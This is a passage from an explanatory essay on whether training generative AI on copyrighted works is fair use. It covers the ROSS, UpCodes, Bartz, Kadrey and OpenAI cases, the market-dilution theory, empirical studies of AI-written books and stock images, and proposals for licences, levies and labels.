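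The Copyright Alliance drew a different lesson, that the fair use analysis in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* should worry generative AI defendants (Madigan, 2026). World IP Review (2026) likewise expects others to reuse the court's framing of fair use, even though generative AI cases are distinct.

The court called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case", and the facts were unusually bad for the defendant. ROSS copied from one company to replace that company's product. A start-up that trained a legal chatbot on Westlaw would be in much the same position, even if the chatbot wrote its own answers. ChatGPT is harder to compare with any single source, since the same model corrects emails, writes code and summarises the news. A court could find that it shares newspapers' purpose of informing readers, or that it has the different purpose of answering requests of every kind.

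### Building standards that became law

In April 2026 the same court had ruled for UpCodes, a for-profit website that copied far more openly. UpCodes posts technical building standards that governments have adopted into law. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the site organises the standards by place, adds local amendments and usually leaves out the latest editions, which governments have not yet adopted. ASTM, which writes and sells such standards, sued and asked for an order requiring UpCodes to take them down while the case continued.

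The court refused because it thought UpCodes was likely to win. Justia's *U.S. 3rd Circuit Court of Appeals Opinion Summaries* reports that three of the four factors favoured the company. UpCodes posted the standards to give the public access to the law, and it had to post them in full because the law incorporated them in full. The trial court had found the evidence of harm to ASTM's market equivocal at best.

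The theory of non-expressive use fits these two decisions poorly. UpCodes's use of the standards was probably fair even though it showed the public every word, while ROSS's use of the headnotes was unfair even though the public saw none of them. A better explanation is whether the defendant had a practical alternative to copying.

| Case | What users received | Could the defendant have avoided the copying? | Result |
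|---|---|---|---|
| *Sega* (1992) | New games | No, it had to study the code | Fair |
| Turnitin (2009) | A report of matching text | No, it had to compare the essays | Fair |
| University libraries (2014) | Page numbers | No, it had to index the books | Fair |
| UpCodes (2026) | The full standards | No, the standards were the law | Probably fair |
| ROSS (2026) | Passages from decisions | Yes, it could have used the decisions | Not fair |

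A developer of a large language model falls between these cases. It cannot teach a model modern English without a great deal of modern writing, most of it under copyright. But it can usually do without any particular book, and with enough money it could commission new prose or buy licences. The developer resembles Accolade if courts ask whether it needed copyrighted text in general, but looks more like ROSS if they ask whether it needed a particular book such as *The Lost Night*.

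### Purchased and pirated books in Bartz v. Anthropic

In June 2025, Judge William Alsup, who heard Andrea Bartz's case against Anthropic in San Francisco, treated the copies Anthropic made for training and the copies it kept in its library as separate uses. He also distinguished the books it had bought from those it had pirated.

Alsup held that the training copies were fair use and called the use "transformative — spectacularly so". Bartz and the other authors had argued that Anthropic was exploiting their expression. Alsup compared the model to a person who reads widely, remembers some of what he admires and draws on it in his own writing. Nobody expects such a reader to pay each time he recalls a book. Alsup accepted that training takes an enormous amount of text and that copying whole books was reasonable for this purpose. He said the authors would have had a different case if Claude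 had given users infringing copies.

The comparison supports the claim that learning from a book is lawful. It offers weaker support for copying the book to learn from it, because a human reader does not make several complete copies. Anthropic could have managed without these authors' books at greater expense, so it might have done worse under the approach in *ROSS*, which a California court does not have to follow.

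Alsup also ruled that it was fair use for Anthropic to scan printed books it had bought. Each scan replaced the purchased copy, saved space and made the text searchable, and Anthropic did not share the scans outside the company.

But Alsup rejected fair use for the pirated library. Anthropic could have bought or borrowed those books, and it meant to keep them even if it never trained on them. Each download replaced a copy that someone could have sold. In his view, Anthropic could not excuse the downloads by later using some of the books for a lawful purpose or buying the same titles.

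Sag thinks a developer's reliance on dubious sources is not a separate use, and would consider it under the fourth factor as part of the effect on the market. Judge Chhabria, who decided Kadrey's case two days after Alsup's ruling, also considered Meta's downloads together with their purpose of training. The Copyright Alliance would count the knowing use of pirated books heavily against fair use for training itself. Alsup's approach makes it easier to see what the owner lost, because an author whose book a company pirates loses a sale whether or not the company trains a model.

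Alsup then let authors sue together over the pirated books. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 books, and the court gave final approval in July 2026. American law allows between $750 and $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, so a jury could have awarded from about $375 million to about $75 billion.

The settlement was compensation for piracy and did not give Anthropic a licence for future training. Under Alsup's ruling, a developer can still buy a second-hand copy of *The Lost Night* for a few dollars, scan it and train on it, and Bartz would receive nothing from the sale. Anthropic never appealed the ruling on the pirated library, and the settlement ended the case, so no higher court reviewed either half of the decision.

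### The case against OpenAI and Microsoft

Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan now has to decide the same question for OpenAI and Microsoft. His court received a dozen lawsuits in April 2025, including ones brought by the *New York Times* and the Authors Guild. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the parties asked Stein in September 2026 to rule on fair use without a trial. He had not ruled by mid-November.

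The news publishers alone claim 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). At the ordinary minimum of $750 per work, damages would exceed $8 billion, though a court might count an entire newspaper issue as a single work.

On 1 September the US Department of Justice filed a statement of interest, a non-binding document that gives the federal government's view in a private lawsuit. Its main argument, quoted in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* (Sag 2026), was that OpenAI copies articles to learn "statistical patterns in written text", including vocabulary, syntax and knowledge, while newspapers publish them "to directly entertain or educate a reading audience". The department therefore considered training highly transformative. It wanted the judge to consider infringing outputs separately and, as Fischer and Flynn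 (2026) note in *Scoop*, did not claim that fair use necessarily covers them.

The department also argued that if developers had to buy licences, only the largest technology companies could afford to train models. Masnick (2026), in *The DOJ’s AI Fair Use Brief Is Correct*, finds this more convincing than the department's warnings about foreign rivals, which he thinks are weak and unnecessary. High licence prices favour rich companies, but so do high prices for computer chips, and nobody expects chip makers to give chips away. The argument is stronger if a developer cannot buy the licences at any realistic cost because it cannot find all the owners. Albanese (2026) points out in *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief* that the department took no position on whether licensing was feasible.

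The filing surprised the Copyright Office, whose report on training is less favourable to developers. The department said in a footnote that the views of the office's head, Shira Perlmutter, did not deserve deference. President Trump tried to dismiss her in 2025, and she is challenging the attempt in court. In the Associated Press' *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case* (2026), a spokesman for the *Times* accused the administration of siding with AI companies "at the expense of the countless American creators whose work they stole."

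ROSS had told its own appeals court about the government's statement, and Thomson Reuters replied that the statement did not help ROSS, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*. The court ruled against ROSS later that month. The ruling is compatible with the government's position, because the government was defending general-purpose language models and ROSS had built a replacement for one product.

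In October both sides in New York filed further briefs. The publishers argued that neither training on their articles nor retrieving them to answer questions was fair use, and that they had not implicitly agreed to either, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). OpenAI answered that training was transformative and that ChatGPT rarely repeats articles. Its expert found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million conversations, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026).

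That is one output in about 830,000 conversations. If the sample is typical, this rate is good evidence that people do not use ChatGPT to read newspaper articles for free, and it fits Sag's test of realistic conditions. The total could still be large because so many people use the service. At this rate, a billion conversations would produce about 1,200 verbatim outputs. A count of verbatim outputs also leaves out close paraphrases, which can infringe too.

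Stein has allowed 56 briefs from outsiders. The screenwriters' unions and the main publishers' associations support the plaintiffs, while library associations, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Authors Alliance support OpenAI and Microsoft. Sag formally supports neither side, though most of his arguments would help OpenAI. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, also supports neither side. It thinks training ChatGPT's models was probably fair use, but fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not.

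The Wikimedia Foundation's position is quite close to the argument for non-expressive use, because retrieval may show users an article's wording and training usually does not. Stein could accept the fair use defence for training and still hold OpenAI liable for some of its answers.

The Copyright Alliance warns that no earlier decision settles the matter, because fair use depends on the facts of each case. This weakens its own use of *ROSS* as well as OpenAI's use of *Bartz*. But a New York judge has to follow the appeals court that decided the Google Books case, and much of the argument is about whether ChatGPT is closer to Google's search tool or to *The Seinfeld Aptitude Test*, which the same court held was not fair use.

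### Whether licences for training data prove a loss

Publishers also say that unlicensed training costs them the fees that developers would otherwise pay. The circularity objection applies here too, because OpenAI owes the *Times* a fee for training only if training is not fair use.

Judges have disagreed about whether harm to a potential market for AI training data weighs against fair use. In the ROSS case, Bibas wrote that "the effect on a potential market for AI training data is enough" (quoted in Sag (2025), *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*). He did not consider it relevant whether Thomson Reuters had ever used its data for training, and the company had refused to license its headnotes to ROSS. Alsup accepted that a market for training licences might develop but held that copyright did not entitle authors to it. According to Brinsa, the appeals court in *ROSS*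 did not need to decide this question because ROSS threatened Westlaw's existing business.

A market for licensing works to train AI now exists. The Copyright Alliance's brief cites OpenAI's agreements with the Associated Press and the German publisher Axel Springer in 2023, Amazon's with the *New York Times* in 2025, and several between record companies and AI music developers. Copyright owners can compare this market with the one in *Texaco*, where the existence of an agency selling photocopying licences helped to defeat fair use.

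These agreements do not all cover the same thing, however. Sag argues that a licence proves little about training if the developer was paying for access to material or to avoid a lawsuit. Suppose a developer pays a newspaper $1 million a year: $500,000 for the clean archive and daily updates, $300,000 for the right to show extracts to users, and $200,000 for protection from a lawsuit over training. If courts held that training was fair use, the developer would still pay the first $800,000. It pays the other $200,000 for permission to train, and only because nobody knows whether permission is necessary.

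When Anthropic bought printed books to scan, it paid only for access to them. If Judge Alsup was right, a company can lawfully train on a published novel for close to the price of a used copy plus the cost of scanning it. Newspapers with paywalls, and websites such as Reddit that control access to a large collection, can charge much more than a novelist whose book is widely available second-hand.

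The parties also disagree about whether a general licensing system could work. Sag notes that collecting societies such as ASCAP, which licenses songs for public performance, handle millions of rights, but he does not think the method can extend to the billions of works on the internet. In a brief that the actor Cate Blanchett joined, the Creative Artists Agency and another group argue that training licences are workable. Both sides may be right about different works. Nobody could negotiate with the author of every web page, but publishers already keep records of who owns the rights in their novels, and the owners of several hundred thousand books were identified in the Anthropic settlement.

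Showing that a licensing market is workable does not remove the circularity, because the market may cover a use that owners have no right to control. In the Grateful Dead case, the New York appeals court avoided this problem by deciding first whether the use was transformative. If Stein follows that order and finds training transformative, training licences will carry little weight. If he finds that it is not, the licences will strengthen a case that the publishers would already be winning.

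European legislators avoided the problem by deciding in advance who needs permission. A 2019 EU directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining unless the owner has expressly reserved that right, so only owners who opt out can charge for this copying. Britain's exception is narrower and covers only non-commercial research, so a company that trains a commercial model in London would ordinarily need licences. It may not need them if it trains the model elsewhere, as Getty's case against Stability showed.

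## Competition from AI works that copy no protected expression

A developer that wins a fair use defence, or that trains only on licensed books, can still sell a service that writes thrillers. Suppose its customers put a thousand of these thrillers on sale, none containing a scene or character from Andrea Bartz's novel *The Lost Night*. Bartz has no claim over any of them, because anyone may write a thriller, but she could lose more readers to them together than to an unauthorised sequel.

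Copyright has always allowed this kind of competition, but the effort of writing used to limit it. A writer who learned the genre from Bartz still needed months, and some talent, to produce one rival book. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mentions an author known as Coral Hart, who reportedly released more than 200 romance novels under 21 pen names in a single year and sold about 50,000 copies, or about 250 per title. Few people would spend a year writing a novel to sell 250 copies, but publishing 200 such novels a year may be a decent business.

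Lawyers call the resulting loss to other authors market dilution. They disagree about whether it counts as market harm under the fourth fair-use factor.

### How the Copyright Office and Judge Chhabria describe the harm

In its May 2025 report, the U.S. Copyright Office took the view that dilution counts as market harm, while admitting that this was "uncharted territory". The statute refers to the effect of a use on the potential market for a work, and the Office read this as covering more than sales lost to copies. If thousands of AI romances go on sale, it reasoned, readers will probably buy fewer of the human-written romances that developers used for training, and have more trouble finding them. Musicians can also lose royalties, because streaming services often pay them from a shared pool. The Office cites a man whom prosecutors charged in 2024 with fraudulently streaming thousands of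 AI-generated songs, which earned him more than $10 million that would otherwise have gone to other musicians.

The following month, Judge Chhabria developed the theory at length in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (N.D. Cal. 2025). Thirteen authors, including Kadrey and the comedian Sarah Silverman, had brought the suit. He considered three ways in which training might harm an author's market. First, the model might reproduce her book, but neither side's expert had got more than 50 words of any plaintiff's book out of Llama. Second, she might lose licence fees for training, but he rejected that argument as circular. Third, people might use the model to flood the market with non-infringing books that compete with hers. He thought this third argument would often win.

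The Supreme Court said in *Campbell* that only harm from substitution counts. Chhabria answered that a reader who buys an AI-generated romance novel instead of one written by a person has substituted one for the other, even if the two books have no sentence or character in common. He explained that courts had not needed to consider this before because a single noninfringing rival book takes few sales, whereas a language model can produce millions of them.

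He expected AI competition to hurt some works much more than others. People read news articles and gardening guides mainly for information, so an accurate AI version may serve them just as well. The typical romance or spy novel could also lose many sales. He was less sure about memoirs, which people choose because of who wrote them. AI books would probably not hurt Agatha Christie's sales, he wrote, but they could keep "the next Agatha Christie" from getting noticed. He also thought they might hurt lesser-known biographies of Lyndon Johnson but not Robert Caro's famous one.

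### Why Meta won

The authors had not mentioned dilution in their complaint or in their own request for judgment. Meta's expert reported that the release of Llama 3 had no discernible effect on sales of the authors' books, at least in the short term. The authors replied with a few pages from an expert who cited articles about AI-generated books flooding Amazon.

Chhabria found this insufficient. The authors had not shown that Llama could write such books, or that the books on Amazon competed with Silverman's memoir or with another plaintiff's study of domestic violence. They had no figures for lost sales and had not compared their position with what it would have been if Meta had trained its models without copyrighted books. Meta had the burden of proving fair use, but once it produced some evidence that it had done no harm, the authors had to respond with more than speculation.

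The missing comparison matters because the fourth factor concerns the effect of the copying, and language models would exist without that copying. A model trained only on old books and other free material might also write romances. Chhabria presumed that it would write them less well, and he noted that Meta's own argument helped the authors on this point. Meta had defended copying whole books by arguing that more good text makes a better model, and a better model is also a stronger competitor.

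His ruling bound only the thirteen authors in the case. He predicted that other authors would often win if they brought better evidence, and suggested that developers would then generally have to buy licences rather than stop training.

### Schoolchildren and other objections

Two days earlier, Judge Alsup had rejected the same theory in Bartz's case. He compared the authors' complaint to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce "an explosion of competing works". He held that copyright does not protect authors from that kind of competition. Chhabria called the comparison inapt, because teaching children to write does not let one person produce countless books with hardly any effort.

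Alsup is right that each competing book is lawful, whether a person or an AI wrote it, and producing more of them does not make any one of them unlawful. But a developer, unlike a child reading a novel, makes copies and has to rely on fair use, and the statute then requires courts to consider the effect on the market. This difference supports Chhabria's conclusion better than his point about speed does.

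Other critics object that the theory is new. *Meta prevails on fair use in AI training in Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), a post on law professor Edward Lee's blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, describes Chhabria's prediction that most training will be illegal as dicta. Dicta are remarks that a judge did not need to make to decide the case, and other judges are free to ignore them. *The Fatal Failures of the Copyright Office's Report on AI*, by the open-internet advocacy group Public Knowledge, calls dilution a "fringe theory" that treats an abundance of creative work as a bad thing. Authors Alliance told the Copyright Office that it knew of no fair-use case that had measured market harm so broadly.

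Meta relied on *Sega v. Accolade*, where the copier also later competed with the copyright owner. Chhabria distinguished that case because Accolade's games gained nothing from the expression it had copied, whereas training on authors' choice and order of words improved Llama's writing.

Novelty alone is a weak objection to a fair-use argument, since courts are supposed to adapt the defence to new technology. It is harder to answer Public Knowledge's other point, that counting a larger supply of works as harm seems odd when American copyright exists to increase that supply. Chhabria answers that copyright is meant to preserve people's incentive to write, and that a flood of AI books weakens it. Whether readers end up better off then depends on how much they value the AI books and how much human writing disappears.

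Sag raises a different problem in his brief in the OpenAI case, arguing that individual rights are "a poor fit for the speculative collective harms" that authors describe as dilution. Copyright gives each author a claim over her own works, but the writers in a genre suffer dilution together, because developers have trained on all their books at once. Sag also cites Zheng Dai and David Gifford's 2026 paper *Outputs of Generative Diffusion Models Are Often Unattributable*, which concerns the kind of model that many image generators use. If nobody can trace an output to particular training works, an artist cannot easily show that her pictures made it possible.

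### Protecting a market or controlling a style

This table uses invented figures to show how much of an author's loss the theory covers. In this example, Bartz's next thriller would sell 10,000 copies if generative AI did not exist.

| What developers train on | Copies she sells |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because no models exist | 10,000 |
| Only licensed books and books out of copyright | 7,500 |
| All books except hers | 7,000 |
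| All books, including hers | 7,000 |

She loses 3,000 sales to AI. She would have lost 2,500 of them to AI even if developers had copied no books unlawfully, so only the other 500 result from unlicensed training. None of the 3,000 lost sales result from the copying of her own books, because the models would write thrillers just as well without them.

Chhabria would count the 500. The fourth factor allows this because the Supreme Court has told judges to ask what would happen if everyone did what the defendant did. Sag objects that the figure is zero for the plaintiff's own books, which are the ones she is suing over.

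On these numbers, dilution gives authors much less protection than the rhetoric about flooded markets suggests, because most of the competition is lawful. The theory also gives them no direct control over style or genre. A human writer could still imitate Bartz, and so could a company whose model had learned from licensed thrillers. She and other authors would gain a say in whether developers may use their books to train software to write like them.

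In practice that could come close to controlling a style, if the only way to teach a model to write like a particular novelist is to train it on her novels. The U.S. Copyright Office counts stylistic imitation as a market harm even if the output resembles no particular work. It quotes the Writers Guild of America's complaint that screenwriters would have to compete with scripts from AI trained on their own work. Chhabria was more cautious and wrote mainly about competition within a subject or genre.

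The Google Books decision is a problem for both versions. If a lost sale counts for little when the customer gets only an unprotected fact elsewhere, the same should be true when the customer gets only an unprotected genre or style. Chhabria's theory avoids this result only if the developer's use of protected expression to build the model is enough to make the lost sale count, even though no customer receives any of that expression.

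Sag accepts that a narrower harm, "indirect expressive substitution", may count in appropriate circumstances. A plausible example is a company that trains a model on one novelist's complete works and sells imitations to her readers. The loss would then fall on one identifiable author and result from copying her books. Chhabria also suggested that training would be less transformative if a developer designed a model specifically to compete with the works used to train it.

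### Human and AI imitations in blind comparisons

In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) tested a model of this kind. They chose 50 critically acclaimed authors, such as Ottessa Moshfegh, and recruited 28 writers, nearly all students or graduates of leading creative-writing programmes. For each task, a writer and an AI model received the same instructions for a passage of 200 to 450 words in the style of one of the authors. The 28 writers and 131 members of the public then compared pairs of passages without knowing which one a person had written.

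When the researchers gave three commercial models only instructions and examples, the expert judges preferred the human passage in 82.7 per cent of comparisons. After the researchers fine-tuned a model on the author's complete works, training it further and so changing its weights, the experts preferred the AI passage 62 per cent of the time. Members of the public preferred the AI passages in both cases, often because they found them easier to follow.

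*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) reports a preregistered comparison of the same kind. It also reports that AI detectors flagged 97 per cent of the passages from models that had received only a prompt, but just 3 per cent of those from fine-tuned models. A reader who wanted to avoid AI books would have trouble recognising one from a fine-tuned model, even with detection software.

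The experiment gives good evidence that further training on an author's books can make an imitation more attractive to expert readers. It therefore helps show how much the copying improves the product, a question Kadrey and the other authors could not answer. But the models that received only a prompt had probably already learned from large numbers of copyrighted books, so the experiment cannot show how well a model would write without training on any. Fine-tuning also did not account for AI's lead among ordinary readers, who buy most novels.

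The judges compared two imitations of Moshfegh, one by AI and one by a less well-known writer. They did not compare AI with Moshfegh herself, so the result is weak evidence about whether anyone would give up her next novel. It is more worrying for the less well-known writer, who is closer to the next Agatha Christie that Chhabria had in mind.

Preferring a passage is also different from buying a book. A 450-word passage can't show whether a plot holds together for 300 pages. The judges paid nothing and did not see an author's name, which many people rely on when choosing novels. Someone who likes both passages might buy both books. To find out whether AI books reduce authors' sales, researchers have to look at what people buy.

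### What has happened to books since 2022

*How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*, published by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that new e-books on Amazon rose from about 120,000 a month in late 2022 to about 300,000 in late 2025. It summarises work by the economists Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel, who sampled more than 330,000 e-books released since 2020 and ran an AI detector on over 50,000 of them.

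Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, found almost no AI text in books from before 2023, but some in more than 60 per cent of new releases by the end of 2025. They measured how widely a book was read by its number of ratings, adjusted for its age. On that measure, AI books did about 61 per cent worse than comparable human ones, though the gap narrowed each year. Most of the gap arose because less successful and less experienced authors were more likely to use AI.

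They also estimated that AI books raised consumer surplus, the value readers get from books beyond what they pay, by less than 1 per cent in 2023 and about 7 per cent in 2025, a small gain for such a large increase in titles. Another version of the paper, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), describes the gain only as modest. The increase mainly added books of middling popularity and did not improve the 200 most popular new books in each category each month.

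Reimers and Waldfogel conclude that AI has not displaced authors who were publishing before it arrived, because those authors have released more books since 2024 than before. The popularity of human-written books also held steady. This is evidence against Chhabria's prediction, but it concerns the number of books and their ratings, not authors' incomes. An author who earns less from each novel might publish more novels to make up the difference.

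Chakrabarty and colleagues used sales figures supplied by one of the five largest publishers to study 14,419 genre novels, almost all self-published, that appeared on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. They classed a book as substantially AI if a detector run on its full text flagged more than a quarter of it. Such books made up 20 per cent of the sample and brought in 11.3 per cent of the revenue in the period around their release, so on average each earned about half as much as a book with no detected AI text. But some sold very well, and the most successful brought in $643,000 from about 80,000 sales. By the second quarter of 2026, substantially AI books accounted for about a fifth of the sample's sales.

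In the study's sample, the number of books selling in a quarter grew 19.2-fold between early 2023 and early 2026 while revenue grew 8.9-fold, so revenue per selling book fell by more than half. Much of this fall may have nothing to do with AI. The sample contains only books published since January 2023, so every book in it was new at the start, but three years later it included many older ones that still sold a few copies. That change alone would probably have lowered average revenue.

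A fairer test compares books at the same age. The researchers added up each book's pre-orders and its sales in the 90 days after release, for books published in 2023 and in 2025. Among books with no detected AI text, average revenue fell between the two years in seven of eight genres. The fall cannot be due simply to badly selling AI books lowering the average, because this comparison leaves them out. The exception was fantasy and horror, where revenue per book rose by 35 per cent. This was also the genre where AI text appeared last and was least common.

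One would expect this pattern from dilution, but eight genres are a small basis for a causal claim, and the researchers describe their results as associational. Readers may have been turning towards fantasy for other reasons. The group of authors with no AI text may also have changed, since writers leave it when they start using AI. If the best-selling writers left, the group's average would fall even if no remaining author lost a sale. Reimers and Waldfogel's finding that successful authors use AI less makes this explanation less likely, though they studied a broader range of books.

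Chakrabarty and colleagues also looked for phrases of five or more words that occur in no more than five books on Google Books and nowhere in a huge sample of the web. One example from an AI novel is "The question circled his mind like a vulture". Such phrases made up 45 per cent of the text of the 50 highest-earning AI books, 37.7 per cent of the 50 highest-earning books with no AI text, and 19.1 per cent of novels that had won or been nominated for major literary prizes. The researchers say that the measure cannot prove copying from any particular book. Copyright rarely protects phrases that short, and if reusing them were infringement, most human bestsellers in the sample would infringe too.

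### Pictures on two websites

The evidence from stock images is better, because one large marketplace accidentally created something like an experiment. In December 2022 it began to let artists sell labelled AI images, but for legal reasons it kept them out of some categories, such as pictures containing brand names. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, compared changes in sales between the categories that allowed AI and those that did not. Anything that affected the whole marketplace, such as a weak economy, should have affected both groups.

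*Generative AI & Creative Goods* (Goldberg, 2026) gives newer estimates. Total sales rose by 82 per cent because of the change, while sales of images made without AI fell by 28 per cent and the number of artists working without AI fell by 29 per cent. For every 100 images that buyers would otherwise have bought, they bought about 72 made without AI and about 110 made with it, so roughly a quarter of the AI sales replaced sales of other images and the rest were new.

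This study comes much closer to proving lost sales than the preference experiment did, and it fits Chhabria's guess that functional images would be especially exposed to competition from AI. Someone who wants to illustrate an article about petrol prices with a woman filling up her car seldom cares who made the picture. But the study does not separate the effect of AI from the effect of unlicensed training, since a generator trained only on licensed photographs could have caused the same losses.

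Artists on Pixiv, a website for anime and manga art, reacted similarly. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) found that illustrators who did not adopt AI posted significantly less after the launch of a prominent image generator. Comic artists, who must keep a consistent style across panels, were less affected. Illustrators' posts also received fewer bookmarks, and those who drew characters that AI users favoured, such as Pokémon, cut back the most. Many of these illustrators were themselves later creators who borrowed other people's characters. Dilution would not give them a claim to Pokémon, but they might have a claim over the use of their own drawings for training.

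### Licences, levies and the European opt-out

If unlicensed training is not fair use, developers will have to pay for books or do without them. Chhabria thought they would find a way to pay. Meta had discussed spending up to $100 million on licences before it turned to pirated copies. It found that authors, not publishers, usually held the training rights, and only one publisher quoted a price. Chhabria expected publishers to acquire these rights from their authors once selling them became profitable. According to the law firm Cline Williams' summary, *U.S. Copyright Office Releases Part Three in Series on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Copyright Office preferred to let a licensing market develop, although it saw some merit in government intervention.

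A licence fee might not match an author's loss. In the table above, models write equally good thrillers with or without Bartz's books, so a developer has little reason to pay her much if she negotiates alone. Thriller writers as a group could ask for more, because models get worse when all their books are removed. Even then, the money would go to people who have already published, and not to the unknown writers Chhabria worried about most, who have nothing in the training data to license. Licensing also would not reduce the number of rival thrillers a model produces.

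A levy could apply to AI developers regardless of what they trained on. Germany has charged makers of recording equipment since 1965 to compensate authors for private copying, and collecting societies distribute the money. A government could similarly charge AI companies a share of their revenue and pay it to authors, without waiting for courts to decide whether training is fair use. Goldberg and Lam think their results may support some compensation for the owners of works used in training, though they did not try to calculate the overall gains and losses.

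The sums a levy would raise per book could be very small or quite large. Meta expected $2 billion to $3 billion in revenue from generative AI in 2025, and at least $460 billion over the following ten years. A levy of 1 per cent on that revenue would have raised $20 million to $30 million in 2025. Shared equally among 500,000 books, about as many as in the Anthropic settlement, that is $40 to $60 per book. On Meta's lowest ten-year forecast, the same levy would raise $4.6 billion, or $9,200 per book.

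Equal shares would pay the estate of Agatha Christie for losses it probably hasn't suffered, and pay a struggling romance writer much less than she has lost. Britain avoids this problem when it compensates authors for library loans because libraries can count how often each book is borrowed, whereas nobody can count how often a model uses one. A fund could pay more to authors in genres where AI has spread furthest, but it would be closer to income support than to payment for the use of a work.

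The European Union relies on the opt-out from text and data mining in its 2019 directive, and its later AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting it. The opt-out lets authors refuse to contribute to a model and lets large publishers sell permission to use their works, but it does little against dilution. In the table, Bartz's sales stay at 7,000 if she alone opts out and rise to 7,500 if every author does, but each author has to decide without knowing what the others will do. An opt-out also comes too late for models that developers have already trained.

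### Contracts and labels

Some of what writers fear would happen even if developers paid for every book, so it can be seen as a labour problem that copyright cannot solve. Hollywood's screenwriters treated it as a labour problem in 2023, when they went on strike for 148 days, largely over AI according to Goldberg and Lam. The contract that ended the strike prevents studios from requiring writers to use AI, whether or not the software's training was lawful. It protects screenwriters' pay and working conditions without giving anyone a right over a style or genre.

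Novelists cannot easily copy this approach, because most of them work for themselves. A self-published romance writer has no employer to strike against, and her competitors belong to no union. After their experiment, Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the participating writers. Many saw AI as a threat to their living. They wanted writers to organise, but they also wanted copyright to be stronger and publishers and online platforms to disclose the use of AI.

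Reimers and Waldfogel point out that Amazon already asks authors to declare AI-generated text but does not tell readers. A label would help readers who want a human author, but it might not save many sales for human authors. The stock-image marketplace required labels from the start, and artists working without AI still lost more than a quarter of their sales. Buyers of novels may care more than buyers of stock images about who made the work. Amazon also limits authors to three new books a day, but that still allows more than a thousand a year, about five times as many as Coral Hart released.
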